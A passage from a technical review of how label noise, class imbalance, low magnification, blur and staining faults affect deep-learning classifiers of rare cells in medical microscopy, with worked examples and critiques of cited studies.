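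The researchers gave Co-teaching the true share of wrong labels, an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic, where that share is unknown. The 50% setting is also far above the overall error rates that reviewers have suggested for blood-cell collections, although a single rare class can easily reach it. Some entries must also be wrong, because at 50% DivideMix is listed with 85.0% accuracy at its best epoch and 90.5% at the epoch chosen on validation data, when the best epoch is by definition the one with the highest accuracy.

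Ma and colleagues rank the methods by overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the common classes. Cell types are also much more evenly represented in BloodMNIST than in an ordinary blood smear. For both reasons, the BloodMNIST results are weak evidence about how the methods treat rare cells.

### Why correct rare labels have high losses

In the previous section's invented example, a reader labels 10,000 cells, correctly identifying 95 blasts, missing 5 and wrongly labeling 198 other cells "blast". About 2% of all labels are wrong. Early in training, the network has learned how common each label is but little about appearance, so it gives every cell a 2.9% probability of being a blast. Correct or not, every "blast" label then has a loss of about 3.5, and every other label has a loss of 0.03.

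Suppose a low-loss rule now discards the 2% of images with the highest losses. These 203 images are all labelled "blast". If losses among the images labelled "blast" differ only by chance, about 29 correct and 61 wrong "blast" labels remain. The rule has removed two-thirds of the real blasts from the training data, and still only 32% of the "blast" labels are correct. The 5 blasts mislabelled as other cells all stay in the training data because their losses are low.

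Co-teaching gradually increases the share of images it discards, to give the network time to learn what each class looks like. But networks learn rare classes late, and each discarded blast image delays that learning further. Methods that replace labels can do more damage. In the example, DivideMix would probably place all 293 "blast" images in the high-loss group and relabel them with the network's current prediction, which is "other".

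*Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on everyday photographs with a 100:1 class imbalance and 50% wrong labels. The training loss did not separate correct from wrong labels in the rare classes, because the network misclassified correctly labelled rare images as common ones.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance with PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes of similar size. With 20% image-dependent label errors, co-teaching, DISC and CDR all beat plain training in every class. The researchers then removed training images to create a 100:1 imbalance. Co-teaching and DISC now did worse than plain training in the rare classes, although their overall accuracy over the last five epochs was higher (87.6% and 88.2%, compared with 82.5%). CDR, which doesn't select images, reached 87.1% overall and still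 beat plain training in every class.

The training sets in this comparison differ in size as well as balance, so imbalance may not explain the whole difference. But a team that ranked the methods by overall accuracy would choose DISC or co-teaching over the method that did better on the rare tissue types.

The most extreme case comes from DermaMNIST, which contains close-up photographs of skin rather than microscopy images. With 20% wrong labels, co-teaching kept almost all correctly labelled images of the most common class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes. Those images had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled images in the dataset. Co-teaching's accuracy on both rare classes was zero. DISC also discarded all correctly labelled images of one of these classes. Overall, co-teaching scored 73.1% over the last five epochs, against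 80.0% for plain training.

### Class weights multiply the remaining errors

Giving rare classes more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the weights apply to wrong labels too. With the 33-fold weight from the blast example, the 198 wrong "blast" labels together count as much as about 6,600 ordinary cells, and the 95 correct ones as much as about 3,100.

Selecting images first and reweighting afterwards can be worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) proposes sampling rare classes more often from the images selected as clean. This can offset a moderate loss of rare images but can't restore a class that has none left. In the blast example, only 90 "blast" labels remain after selection, and two-thirds of them are wrong. Full balancing would make each of the 90 count as much as 108 others.

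The overall share of wrong labels in a dataset is a poor guide to how well a balanced classifier will do. In *CARE*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained network on everyday photographs with a 10:1 class imbalance and half the labels wrong. The network reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% when all labels were correct. An existing correction method reduced the share of wrong labels from 50% to 24%, but overall accuracy rose only to 79.6%, and accuracy on rare classes fell from 78.8% to 78.2%. With different settings, the same method left 25% of labels wrong and lowered overall accuracy to 76.8%.

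The researchers' own method left more labels wrong (28%), but accuracy rose to 80.9% overall and 80.2% on rare classes. They attribute the difference to how well each method corrected rare-class labels, since rebalancing gives those labels the most influence. Label noise also distorts the class counts that methods such as logit adjustment use to calculate their offsets. In the blast example, the recorded labels show 293 blasts instead of 100.

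CARE combines the recorded label, a fine-tuned image network and a pretrained model that compares each image with the class names. When a class is rare, CARE considers fewer candidate classes from the two models, so agreement must be closer. It may work less well on blood cells, because a general model trained on captions may have learned little about what distinguishes a promyelocyte from a myelocyte.

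### Judging each class by its own standard

If losses differ mainly between classes, a method can compare each image only with others that have the same label. Wei and colleagues average the features of all images in a class into a prototype, then use each image's distance from it instead of its loss. For each class, they fit two bell curves to these distances and treat the images in the group nearer the prototype as correctly labelled.

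They measured how often a correctly labelled image lay closer to the prototype than a wrongly labelled one, where chance is 50%. With 20% wrong labels, the figure was 95% for classes with more than 100 images and 83% for those with fewer than 20. With 50% wrong labels, the figures were 92% and 74%. Distance to the prototype therefore still helps distinguish correct from wrong labels in rare classes, but less than in common ones.

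The method assumes that most images near the centre of a class belong there. In the blast example, 68% of the "blast" labels are wrong, so the average of the images labelled "blast" may lie closer to ordinary cells than to blasts, and the method could keep mislabelled cells and reject real blasts. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) adds that very frequent label errors distort the features, which further weakens methods of this kind.

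Ma and colleagues' remedy, MedSSL, modifies DISC or DivideMix in three ways. It uses label smoothing during the warm-up, adds reverse cross-entropy to the loss on selected images, and sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. The threshold depends on

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\log(n_k/n_{\min})}{\log(n_{\max}/n_{\min})}$$

Here *n*ₖ is the number of images in the class, and *n*ₘᵢₙ and *n*ₘₐₓ are the numbers in the smallest and largest classes. The value runs from 0 for the rarest class to 1 for the most common. If the rarest class has 20 images and the most common has 10,000, a class of about 450 gets a threshold halfway between the two limits. The published formula appears to contain an error, because it assigns the limit meant for common classes to the rarest one.

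The researchers measured MedSSL's gains on three datasets with real label errors, none of which contains microscopy images. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain retinal photographs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from written reports. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain, last five epochs | DISC, last five epochs | DISC with MedSSL, last five epochs | Plain, epoch chosen on validation data | DISC with MedSSL, epoch chosen on validation data |
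|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 46.4 | 45.2 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Kaggle DR+ | 65.6 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| CheXpert | 37.1 | 31.4 | 40.7 | 34.3 | 41.2 |

DISC had the highest scores on BloodMNIST with synthetic errors, but it did worse than plain training on all three of these datasets. On DRTiD, DISC recognised almost only the first of the five grades of eye disease, and co-teaching failed completely on the last two grades.

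MedSSL improved DISC by 9 to 14 points over the last five epochs. Its advantage is much smaller if a team stops training when validation accuracy is highest. At that point, MedSSL was about 1 point worse than plain training on DRTiD, 2 points better on Kaggle DR+ and 7 points better on CheXpert. Ma and colleagues don't report separate results for the class-specific thresholds or accuracy by class for MedSSL, so its effect on rare classes is unknown.

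### Sending suspect labels to an expert

A team can also use a network to find doubtful labels and have a person decide what to do with them. Confident learning is one way to find these labels. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a network trained on the others, so that no network has memorised the labels it is used to check. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the images labelled with it. An image labelled "segmented" becomes suspect if its predicted probability of being a band neutrophil exceeds the average for images labelled "band". Each class therefore has its own threshold, which is usually lower for rare classes.

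Automatically deleting examples suspected of being mislabelled can still make a classifier worse. Ashraf, Quiñones Robles and colleagues (2022), in *A loss-based patch label denoising method for improving whole-slide image analysis*, used images of stomach tissue on which pathologists had outlined abnormal areas. The outlines also enclosed some normal tissue, so the small image patches cut from them had real label errors. In a four-class task, plain training scored 73.4%, co-teaching 71.3% and confident learning, used as a filter, 70.7%. Their own filter reached 89.5%, but they seem to have filtered the test patches too, which would have made the test easier.

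Zhang, Shou and colleagues, in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (July 2026), chose images for review using their losses throughout training. They trained a network for eight epochs and recorded each image's loss after every epoch. They then summarised each image's losses with six numbers, including the average, the point of steepest fall and the size of that fall. A clustering program used these numbers to divide the images into two groups, one presumed correctly labelled and one suspect.

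The experiment used 10,788 retinal photographs, half of them showing disease that needed referral. The team had deliberately reversed 648 labels (6%). The method flagged 980 images, and about half of these (488) had wrong labels, which was 75% of the errors. Correcting the flagged labels and retraining raised accuracy from 95.93% to 96.50%, a gain of 8 images on a test set of 1,400. Training on entirely correct labels gave 96.57%.

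Zhang and colleagues tested only two classes of equal size. With a rare class, many correctly labelled images would probably have high losses throughout training and be flagged as possibly mislabelled. But if a haematologist spends a few seconds reviewing each of these images and confirms its label, the image stays in the training set.

Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested selection and review together on imbalanced data in *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*. Besides loss, their method can use how much an image's gradient varies between epochs, which reduces the bias against images that are merely hard to learn. On skin photographs with half the labels wrong, co-teaching alone identified no images of dermatofibroma, a rare skin growth, as clean. Adding gradient variation raised the figure to 20%, but it varied widely between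 runs.

Another test used 15,924 colorectal tissue images with a 100:1 imbalance and made 70% or 80% of the labels wrong at random. The network matched the macro-F1 of one trained on correct labels (0.894) after the "expert" reviewed 300 labels in the 70% case and 400 in the 80% case. The skin images needed far more reviews, about 3,200 of 17,731 labels with 40% wrong and 3,900 with 50% wrong. In both tests, the "expert" only restored the original label. Random errors are also easier to detect than those of a pathologist who confuses two similar tissues.

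Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied labels from real annotators in *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, using electron microscope images of kidney biopsies. Five medical students drew boxes around deposits that help to diagnose kidney disease, and three senior pathologists supplied the reference boxes. Because the task was to locate deposits, the score was average precision, which combines precision and sensitivity over all confidence thresholds. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a reference box.

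A network trained on the students' boxes scored 48.4%, and one trained on the pathologists' boxes scored 70.1%. A training method designed to tolerate inaccurate boxes reached only 49.9%. Tan and colleagues then had pathologists relabel 200 images, mostly those on which the students and two networks disagreed most, and check the doubtful boxes in the remaining images. This raised the score to 67.2% at 27% of the cost of full expert labelling. Choosing the 200 images at random gave 64.1% at 32% of the cost, so most of the improvement came from involving experts rather than from how the images were chosen.

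For a rare class, checking every image with that label may be the most efficient plan. In the blast example, reviewing the 293 "blast" labels would correct 198 of the 203 errors, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 6 errors. WBCBench has 104 training images labelled as plasma cells or prolymphocytes, so an expert could review all of them in a short session.

That would not find rare cells that readers labelled as common ones. Gitau and colleagues found many of these among cells that their network had reassigned from a common class to a rarer lookalike, such as from "lymphocyte" to "variant lymphocyte". Checking such cells first would therefore correct more labels per hour and add examples to the rare classes. The team did not report results for a network retrained on the corrected labels, so the effect on classifying rare blood cells remains unmeasured.

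## Low magnification, blur and small images

An expert can correct a wrong label only if the image shows enough detail to judge the cell. Low magnification, poor focus and small network inputs all remove fine detail, and no later processing can recover it. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because colour and general shape are often enough to identify the common classes. The loss most affects classes that differ from a lookalike only in fine detail.

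### Three limits on detail

Magnification is the ratio of a specimen's apparent size to its real size. It doesn't determine how much detail an image contains. The first limit on detail is optical resolution, the smallest distance at which two points still appear separate:

$$d = \frac{0.61\,\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the objective lens collects. The table gives the result for green light (550 nanometres) and three typical objectives, each used with a 10× eyepiece.

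| Objective | Total magnification | Numerical aperture | Smallest resolvable distance | Largest suitable pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 100× | 0.25 | 1.3 µm | 0.67 µm |
| 40× | 400× | 0.65 | 0.52 µm | 0.26 µm |
| 100×, oil | 1,000× | 1.25 | 0.27 µm | 0.13 µm |

The young ring form of a malaria parasite is 1 to 2 micrometres (µm) across. At a numerical aperture of 0.25, a 1.5 µm ring is barely wider than the smallest resolvable distance, so it looks like a dot and is easy to confuse with a speck of stain. At an aperture of 1.25, the same ring is five to six times as wide as the smallest resolvable distance, which is enough to show a dark nucleus on a thin circle of cytoplasm.

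The second limit is pixel size, the width of specimen that each camera pixel covers. An image needs at least two pixels per resolvable distance, a sampling rule used in *Length-scale study in deep learning prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The last column of the table follows from this rule. Larger pixels lose some of the lens's resolution, while smaller ones mainly make the file bigger.

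Magnification alone does not determine an image's pixel size or sharpness. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoding (digital) histopathology* that two slide scanners can both operate at 40× while one produces pixels of 0.5 µm and the other 0.25 µm. Even at the same pixel size, the scanner with the lower aperture gives a blurrier image. They therefore advise researchers to report both the objective and the pixel size of a dataset.

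The last limit is the network's input size. Suppose a camera photographs a red cell at 1,000× with pixels of 0.1 µm, and software cuts out a square 10 µm wide, or 100 × 100 pixels. Shrinking this crop to 28 × 28, the size of the original BloodMNIST images, makes each pixel cover 0.36 µm. The finest detail the image can hold is then about 0.7 µm, so it contains less detail than a good photograph taken at 400×.

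### Enlarging, shrinking and cropping

Software enlarges an image by calculating new pixels as weighted averages of their neighbours. Enlarging the 100-pixel crop to 224 × 224, a common input size for neural networks, reduces the pixel size to 0.045 µm, but the finest visible detail is still 0.27 µm. Microscopists call this empty magnification. Many different specimens could have produced the same small image, so the pixels alone aren't enough to determine which one did.

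Shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels reduces sensor noise but removes any detail finer than two of the new pixels. If the software skips pixels instead, fine textures can also turn into coarse patterns that don't exist in the specimen.

Cropping preserves detail but discards the surroundings. It can also hide a cell's size if the software fits each crop tightly around a cell and then resizes all crops to the same width. A small lymphocyte then fills as much of the frame as a large monocyte. Cutting every crop to the same width in micrometres avoids this.

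Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of lost detail and lost surroundings separately. They trained a ResNet-18 on lung-tumour slides from 158 patients to predict which early cancers would spread to the brain. To remove detail, they shrank each image and enlarged it back to its original size, then retrained and retested the network on these images. Accuracy on single images fell quickly as the finest visible detail coarsened from 1.2 to 5.1 µm, then levelled out.

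The images were cropped to remove the surroundings, then enlarged. Accuracy rose with crop width up to 41 µm, or about five cells, and then more slowly to nearly 80% at 114 µm. Even the most degraded images gave better results than guessing, probably because some information remained in the colours.

Whether to shrink or crop therefore depends on the task. *Large-scale pretraining on pathological images* (2023) tested a network that identified which organ a tissue image came from. The network's accuracy was 87.9% with the widest crop and 28.3% with a crop about a fifth as wide, enlarged to the same input size. Hakoshima, Tobino and Nakajima (2026), in *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition*, also found that shrinking the whole view usually worked better than cropping it at full detail. They classified wastewater sludge, whose clumps can be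 wider than the crop, and expect that tasks based on fine texture could give the opposite result. A blood-cell crop normally contains the whole cell already, so shrinking is the greater risk.

### Focus, sensor noise and compression

A lens with a high numerical aperture (NA) resolves finer detail but keeps a thinner layer in focus. The layer's thickness is roughly *nλ*/NA², where *λ* is the wavelength of light and *n* is 1 for air and about 1.5 for immersion oil. It is about 9 µm at an NA of 0.25, 1.3 µm at 0.65 and 0.5 µm at 1.25. A parasite 2 µm above the plane of focus is therefore sharp at an NA of 0.25 but blurred at 1.25. As Dammak and colleagues note, neither higher magnification nor finer pixels will improve an image that is out of focus.

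Sensor noise hides the finest details first, because lenses transmit them with the least contrast. Part of this noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 1% from one exposure to the next, while a pixel that receives 100 varies by about 10%. Short exposures and small pixels therefore give noisier images. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves this variation but doubles the pixel width.

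JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the finest variation within each block least accurately. At 0.1 µm per pixel, a malaria ring is only about two blocks wide, so strong compression can alter its shape. Large structures are less affected. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* (Haisch, Liesche-Starnecker and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on finding glomeruli, the filtering units of the kidney. Moderate compression lowered the detection score only from 0.781 to 0.780. Shrinking the images eightfold gave the best results, because whole glomeruli then fitted into the network's field of view.

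Blurs from different sources add up, though not in a simple sum. If each spreads a point into a bell curve, their widths combine as

$$b = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2}$$

If the lens causes 0.27 µm of blur, poor focus 0.5 µm and shrinking the image 0.7 µm, the combined blur is 0.90 µm. A perfect lens would reduce it only to 0.86 µm. In this example, a larger network input would help much more than a better microscope.

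Training on blurred images makes a network more tolerant of blur. Haisch and colleagues describe an experiment by Neary-Zajiczek and colleagues, who simulated low-aperture lenses on images of breast tissue. On one dataset, BreaKHis, a network retrained at a simulated aperture of 0.04 reached about 97% accuracy, compared with 99% on the original images. Accuracy fell further without retraining.

The resolution formula gives an aperture of 0.04 a limit of about 8 µm, roughly the width of a red cell. The retrained network must therefore have relied on colour and the broad arrangement of the tissue, which can be enough to tell benign from malignant tissue but not to find a parasite inside a red cell. Another limitation is that simulated blur, including the software-made blur in WBCBench, is more uniform than real blur.

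### More cells or more detail

A photograph at low magnification covers more of the slide, which helps when a patient has few parasites. At 100 parasites per microlitre, about one red cell in 50,000 is infected. If each photograph at 1,000× shows 200 cells, then 100 photographs show 20,000, and the chance that at least one of these cells is infected is

$$1 - e^{-20{,}000/50{,}000} = 33\%$$

At 400×, each photograph covers about nine times the area, according to the field sizes in *Towards Low-Cost and Efficient Malaria Detection* (Sultani, Nawaz and colleagues, 2021). 100 photographs then show 180,000 cells, and the chance of including an infected one rises to 97%. Even if the classifier recognised only half of the infected cells, it would find at least one infected cell in 83% of such patients. But it would raise nine times as many false alarms if its error rate on uninfected cells stayed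 the same, and the loss of detail would probably increase that rate.

Sultani and colleagues measured how magnification affects detectors' ability to find parasites and identify their life stages. A haematologist marked infected cells in 1,257 regions of thin smears at 1,000×, and the team then photographed the same regions at 400× and 100×. For their best detector, Faster R-CNN, the table gives average precision (%), averaged over the parasite's life stages.

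| Training images | Tested at 1,000× | Tested at 400× | Tested at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 66.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| 400× | 56.9 | 61.1 | 1.4 |
| 100× | 25.4 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

When the training and test images had the same magnification, moving from 1,000× to 400× lowered the score by about 6 points, while moving to 100× halved it. Testing at a different magnification from the one used in training usually lowered the score more. The detector trained at 1,000× lost more than half its score at 400×, but the one trained at 400× still worked fairly well at 1,000×. Sultani and colleagues suggest that the sharper training images led the network to rely on fine texture that the coarser images lack.

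A magnification of 400× could be better for deciding whether a patient has malaria, because the larger area may outweigh the 6-point difference. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold gain in scanning speed, but its field sizes imply a ninefold gain.

The same experiment shows that magnification is a poor guide to image quality. The team photographed the regions again at 1,000× through a microscope that cost about $160 instead of $3,000. The detector trained on the expensive microscope's images scored only 17.1 on these blurrier images, although differences in colour also contributed. The score rose to 37.5 when the team trained the detector on images altered to resemble the cheap microscope's and used the matching pairs of photographs.

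*AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, a review of earlier studies, cites systems for cytology, malaria and other parasitic infections that used lower magnification and were about as accurate as manual microscopy.

In breast surgery, low magnification saves time. In *Clinical Feasibility of Low-Magnification Fluorescence Imaging for Breast Cancer Margin Detection*, Niu, Afshin and colleagues (2026) compared 4× and 10× objectives for checking whether cancer remains at the edge of removed tissue. Scanning took a few minutes at 4× and more than 15 at 10×. They divided images of 55 tissue samples into patches, classified each patch with a vision transformer, and combined the results for each sample. At both magnifications, the method correctly identified 26 of 27 malignant samples and all 28 benign ones, missing the same cancer each time.

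This is weak evidence that the two objectives are equally good. With 26 of 27 cancers found, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 81% to almost 100%. Niu and colleagues also chose the decision thresholds on the samples they tested, which inflates both results. The 10× patches were 1,000 pixels wide and the 4× patches 400, but the team shrank them for the network, which may have removed much of the extra detail at 10×.

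### Which classes lose most

In *Performance of deep learning models in predicting the nugent score*, Watanabe, Watari and colleagues (2024) compared two magnifications for diagnosing bacterial vaginosis from Gram-stained smears and reported results for each class. In bacterial vaginosis, other bacteria replace the vagina's usual *Lactobacillus*. At a Japanese hospital, they took ten photographs of each of 151 slides at 400× and ten at 1,000×. They trained a separate network for each magnification and kept all the images from a slide in the same data split.

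| True class | Test images | Correct at 400× | Correct at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal bacteria | 70 | 70 | 56 |
| No bacteria | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Altered bacteria | 40 | 12 | 38 |
| Bacterial vaginosis | 140 | 118 | 124 |
| All | 310 | 260 | 277 |

Overall accuracy was 84% at 400× and 89% at 1,000×. Watanabe and colleagues consider this difference clinically acceptable, but sensitivity for altered bacteria was 30% at 400× and 95% at 1,000×. This class is the rarest and is an intermediate stage between normal and diseased. Its published "agreement rates", 50% and 57%, are precision values, so they don't show the difference in sensitivity. Macro-F1 works out to 0.77 at 400× and 0.88 at 1,000×.

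The team also combined the last two classes into one positive group and the first two into one negative group. The 400× network was then 94% accurate and the 1,000× network 95%, but they made different kinds of errors. The 400× network missed 18 of 180 positive images and had no false positives, while the 1,000× network missed one positive image and had 15 false positives among 130 negative images.

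Lost detail may not explain the whole difference. The 1,000× network classified more images as "altered" overall, 67 compared with 24 at 400×, so a different threshold might have reduced the difference. The 40 altered images also came from only four slides.

Wiebe and colleagues, whose work Haisch and colleagues also review, found a similar pattern in lung tissue. They filtered images from more than 2,000 slides to remove detail. Their network could still separate normal tissue from cancer when each pixel covered 128 µm, but it became unreliable at telling two common types of lung cancer apart once pixels exceeded 16 µm.

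One study's report of a much larger effect on rare classes is probably a mistake. *CHAMMI-75* (Agrawal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a network could identify the part of a cell that contained a glowing protein, using research images of single cells at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and versions shrunk to 256 × 256. With 19 classes, average precision weighted equally by class fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%. With 31 classes, it apparently fell from 59.6% to 44.4%, and the researchers concluded that shrinking makes the network miss some rare classes.

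However, the high-resolution scores for 31 classes match those for 19 classes to two decimal places on both reported measures, so someone probably copied them from one task to the other. Three other networks, tested only on the small images, also scored 13 to 17 points lower with 31 classes than with 19. The drop of 15 points therefore probably reflects the harder task, and the effect of shrinking the images on the rare classes is unknown.

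### Super-resolution can invent detail

Super-resolution networks learn from pairs of sharp and degraded images to produce a plausible sharp version of a new blurred image. The detail they add comes from the training images, not from the patient's cell.

This is a particular risk for rare cells. Suppose blur hides whether a neutrophil's nucleus narrows into separate lobes. If nearly all the neutrophils in the training images were segmented, the most plausible sharp version has lobes, even if the cell is really a band neutrophil. A classifier or a haematologist would then see clear evidence for the wrong class, whereas the blurred original shows that the answer is uncertain.

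Virtual staining, a related technique, gives an idea of how often networks add objects that aren't there. *Virtual Gram staining of label-free bacteria using darkfield microscopy and deep learning* (2024) describes a network that converts images of unstained bacteria into images that look Gram-stained. In a comparison with real stained images, about 1.5% of the bacteria were false additions, and about 3% had the wrong stain colour. Super-resolution of blood cells could have a higher or lower error rate, and the rate for rare cells could differ from the average.

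### Magnification as a shortcut

Networks can easily detect the scale of an image. Zaveri, Kalra and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Magnification Levels in Microscopic Snapshots*, trained a classifier to recognise magnification from image features, because microscope photographs are often stored without that information. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a network trained on unlabelled tissue images grouped them strongly by magnification.

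A network can use magnification as a shortcut if one class was photographed at a different magnification from the others. For example, a team might take common cells from routine slides at 400× and blasts from a teaching collection at 1,000×. The network can then separate the classes by texture sharpness and still score well on test images from the same two sources, but it would miss blasts in a clinic that photographs every cell at 400×. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol of a study on prostate biopsies, describes the same problem with scanners: if patients at one site have more severe disease, a network can learn to associate that site's scanner with a severe grade.

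Adding rare cells from public collections can create this kind of shortcut. When Srivastava and colleagues did this for WBCBench, about 97% of their plasma cells came from other laboratories, while most of their segmented neutrophils still came from the competition. A classifier could then use any difference in scale, sharpness or colour between the sources to help predict the class. This may be one reason the added images improved their score so little.

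The most direct remedy is to train the network on images of every class at every scale. Randomly resizing images during training only partly achieves this, because an enlarged 400× image is still blurrier than a real 1,000× one. Reducing the sharper images to the resolution of the coarsest removes that difference but loses detail.

### Training at several scales

Training at several scales also helps when a clinic uses a different magnification from the training set. In the experiment on identifying organs, a network trained and tested with 0.29 µm pixels reached 86.3% accuracy, while one trained at 0.52 µm reached 44.0% on the same test. Training on a range from 0.10 to 0.52 µm gave 85.6%, less than a percentage point below the network trained at the test scale.

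Networks trained at only a few pixel sizes can be less accurate at the sizes in between. *Mind the Gap* compared networks trained at four standard pixel sizes (0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 µm) with networks trained on the continuous range from 0.25 to 2 µm. The researchers produced intermediate sizes by cropping a larger or smaller area and resizing it. For example, shrinking a crop 336 pixels wide at 0.5 µm to 224 pixels gives a pixel size of 0.75 µm. In a test on 16 tumour types, continuous training raised balanced accuracy by up to 4 points at sizes between the standard ones. At 2 µm, existing foundation models trained mainly at 0.5 µm scored up to 12 points lower than a multi-scale model.

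In *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology* (2018), lower magnification consistently increased errors in slide classification. Taking the highest score from three networks, each trained at a different magnification, worked better than using any one of them alone.

Another approach tries to remove information about magnification from the network's features. *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures* (Ezuma and Medaiyese, 2026) adds a second classifier that predicts magnification from those features. Training reverses the sign of this classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature layers, so they learn to make magnification harder to predict. The main classifier still learns to separate benign from malignant tissue.

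The tests used BreaKHis, which has 7,909 breast-tissue images from 82 patients at 40×, 100×, 200× and 400×. In each test, the classifier was trained on images at three magnifications and tested on images from different patients at the fourth. The table gives the results in percent. Specificity is the share of benign images classified correctly, and benign images make up only 31% of the dataset.

| Magnification left out | Sensitivity, plain training | Sensitivity, scale removed | Specificity, plain training | Specificity, scale removed |
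|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 95.9 | 97.2 | 65.4 | 58.9 |
| 100× | 94.5 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 86.5 |
| 200× | 96.9 | 98.1 | 66.7 | 79.4 |
| 400× | 93.1 | 95.8 | 81.4 | 68.6 |

With scale information removed, the model detected slightly more cancers in every test but misclassified more benign images, the less common class, in three of the four. A different threshold might restore some of the balance between the classes, since the method ranked images better than plain training did at every magnification except 400×.

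These tests can't show whether the method removes a shortcut, because scale doesn't predict the label in BreaKHis. At every magnification, 68% to 69% of the images are malignant. If all the images of a rare class come from one magnification, hiding the scale may also hide real features of that class. New photographs of the rare class at the other magnifications would let the network learn to separate the features of the class from the effects of magnification.

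## Poor staining and differences between laboratories

A classifier can mislabel even a sharp image if the stain differs from the one in the training images or has failed. A different stain shows the same structures in other colours, which software can often correct. When a stain fails, some structures have too little dye to be visible, and colour correction cannot recover them.

### What goes wrong at the staining bench

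In Giemsa and Wright's stains, acidic eosin binds to alkaline substances such as haemoglobin, while methylene blue and related alkaline dyes bind to acidic substances such as DNA. The balance between them depends on the pH of the water, so a small error in preparing the water changes the colour of every cell.

The age of the stain matters too. *Laboratory diagnosis of malaria*, a staining guide, explains that concentrated Giemsa keeps indefinitely if no moisture gets in, and improves with age. The diluted stain must be made fresh each day, and a busy laboratory may have to replace it more often. Batches also differ in how long they take to work, so WHO advises staff to judge the time partly from experience with the stain they are using. Stains also fade in light, so an archived slide may look paler than it did when new.

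The table lists common faults in blood smears.

| Fault | Effect on the image | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Old diluted stain | Pale nuclei, dark specks of dye | Missed parasites, or specks mistaken for them |
| Acidic water | Bright pink red cells, pale nuclei | Missed parasites |
| Alkaline water | Grey-blue red cells | Blue cytoplasm of a parasite hard to see |
| Too little time in the stain | Everything pale | Small granules and dots invisible |
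| Too much time in the stain | Everything dark | Detail inside the nucleus hidden |
| Smear too thick | Dark, overlapping cells | Parasites and cell outlines hidden |
| Poor washing | Scum and debris on the film | Debris mistaken for parasites or platelets |
| Slow drying | Shiny gaps inside red cells | Gaps mistaken for ring forms |

Thick smears can also fail if heat or stray methanol fixes the film before staining, because the red cells then don't burst and their haemoglobin hides the parasites.

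### Colour as a sum of dyes

Most methods of colour correction rely on a physical law, the Beer–Lambert law. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, applied it to ordinary colour photographs. Let *I* be the share of light that passes through the specimen in one of the camera's three colours. The optical density is the negative logarithm of *I*, and each dye adds to it separately:

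$$\text{OD}_c = -\log_{10} I_c = \sum_k v_{ck}\,s_k$$

Here *s*ₖ is the amount of dye *k* at that pixel, and *v* is how strongly one unit of the dye absorbs colour *c*. The three values of *v* for one dye form its stain vector. In an invented example, one unit of a blue dye adds 0.6 to the optical density in red light, 0.4 in green and 0.1 in blue, and one unit of a pink dye adds 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. A pixel with one unit of blue dye and half a unit of pink has densities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.20, and lets through 22% of the red light, 20% of the green and 63% of the blue. Given both stain vectors, software can calculate the amounts of the two dyes from the three densities.

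The same law explains why software cannot repair a failed stain. Suppose a well-stained nucleus has an optical density of 1.0 and the surrounding cytoplasm 0.3, so they let through 10% and 50% of the light. If a weak stain cuts both densities to a fiftieth, they let through 95.5% and 98.6%, a difference of only 8 of a camera's 256 brightness levels. Software can restore the original average colours by multiplying the densities by 50, but this also multiplies the random variation between pixels. If each pixel of clear glass receives 10,000 photons, the difference in density between nucleus and cytoplasm is about 50 times the random variation of a nucleus pixel in the good stain. In the weak stain it is about 3 times, before and after the correction, and if no dye bound at all there is no difference.

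### Macenko normalisation

Stain normalisation alters an image's colours to match a reference stain. The method of Macenko and colleagues remains one of the most widely used. It estimates the stain vectors from each image, as follows:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density.
2. Discard pixels with a density below 0.15, which are nearly clear.
3. Find the plane that best fits the remaining pixels. With two dyes, all pixels should lie close to one plane.
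4. Project the pixels onto this plane and record the direction of each one as an angle, which depends on the mix of dyes but not on their total amount.
5. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of these angles as the two stain vectors. No pixel can contain a negative amount of dye, so every mixture should lie between the two pure dyes.
6. Calculate the amount of each dye at every pixel.
7. Scale the amounts so that the 99th percentile for each dye matches the reference.
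8. Rebuild the image with the reference's stain vectors.

Macenko and colleagues designed the method for haematoxylin and eosin, the usual pair of dyes for tissue, and warn that results are sometimes inconsistent with three or more stains. A blood film contains at least three substances that absorb light, because haemoglobin has its own colour in addition to the dyes eosin and methylene blue.

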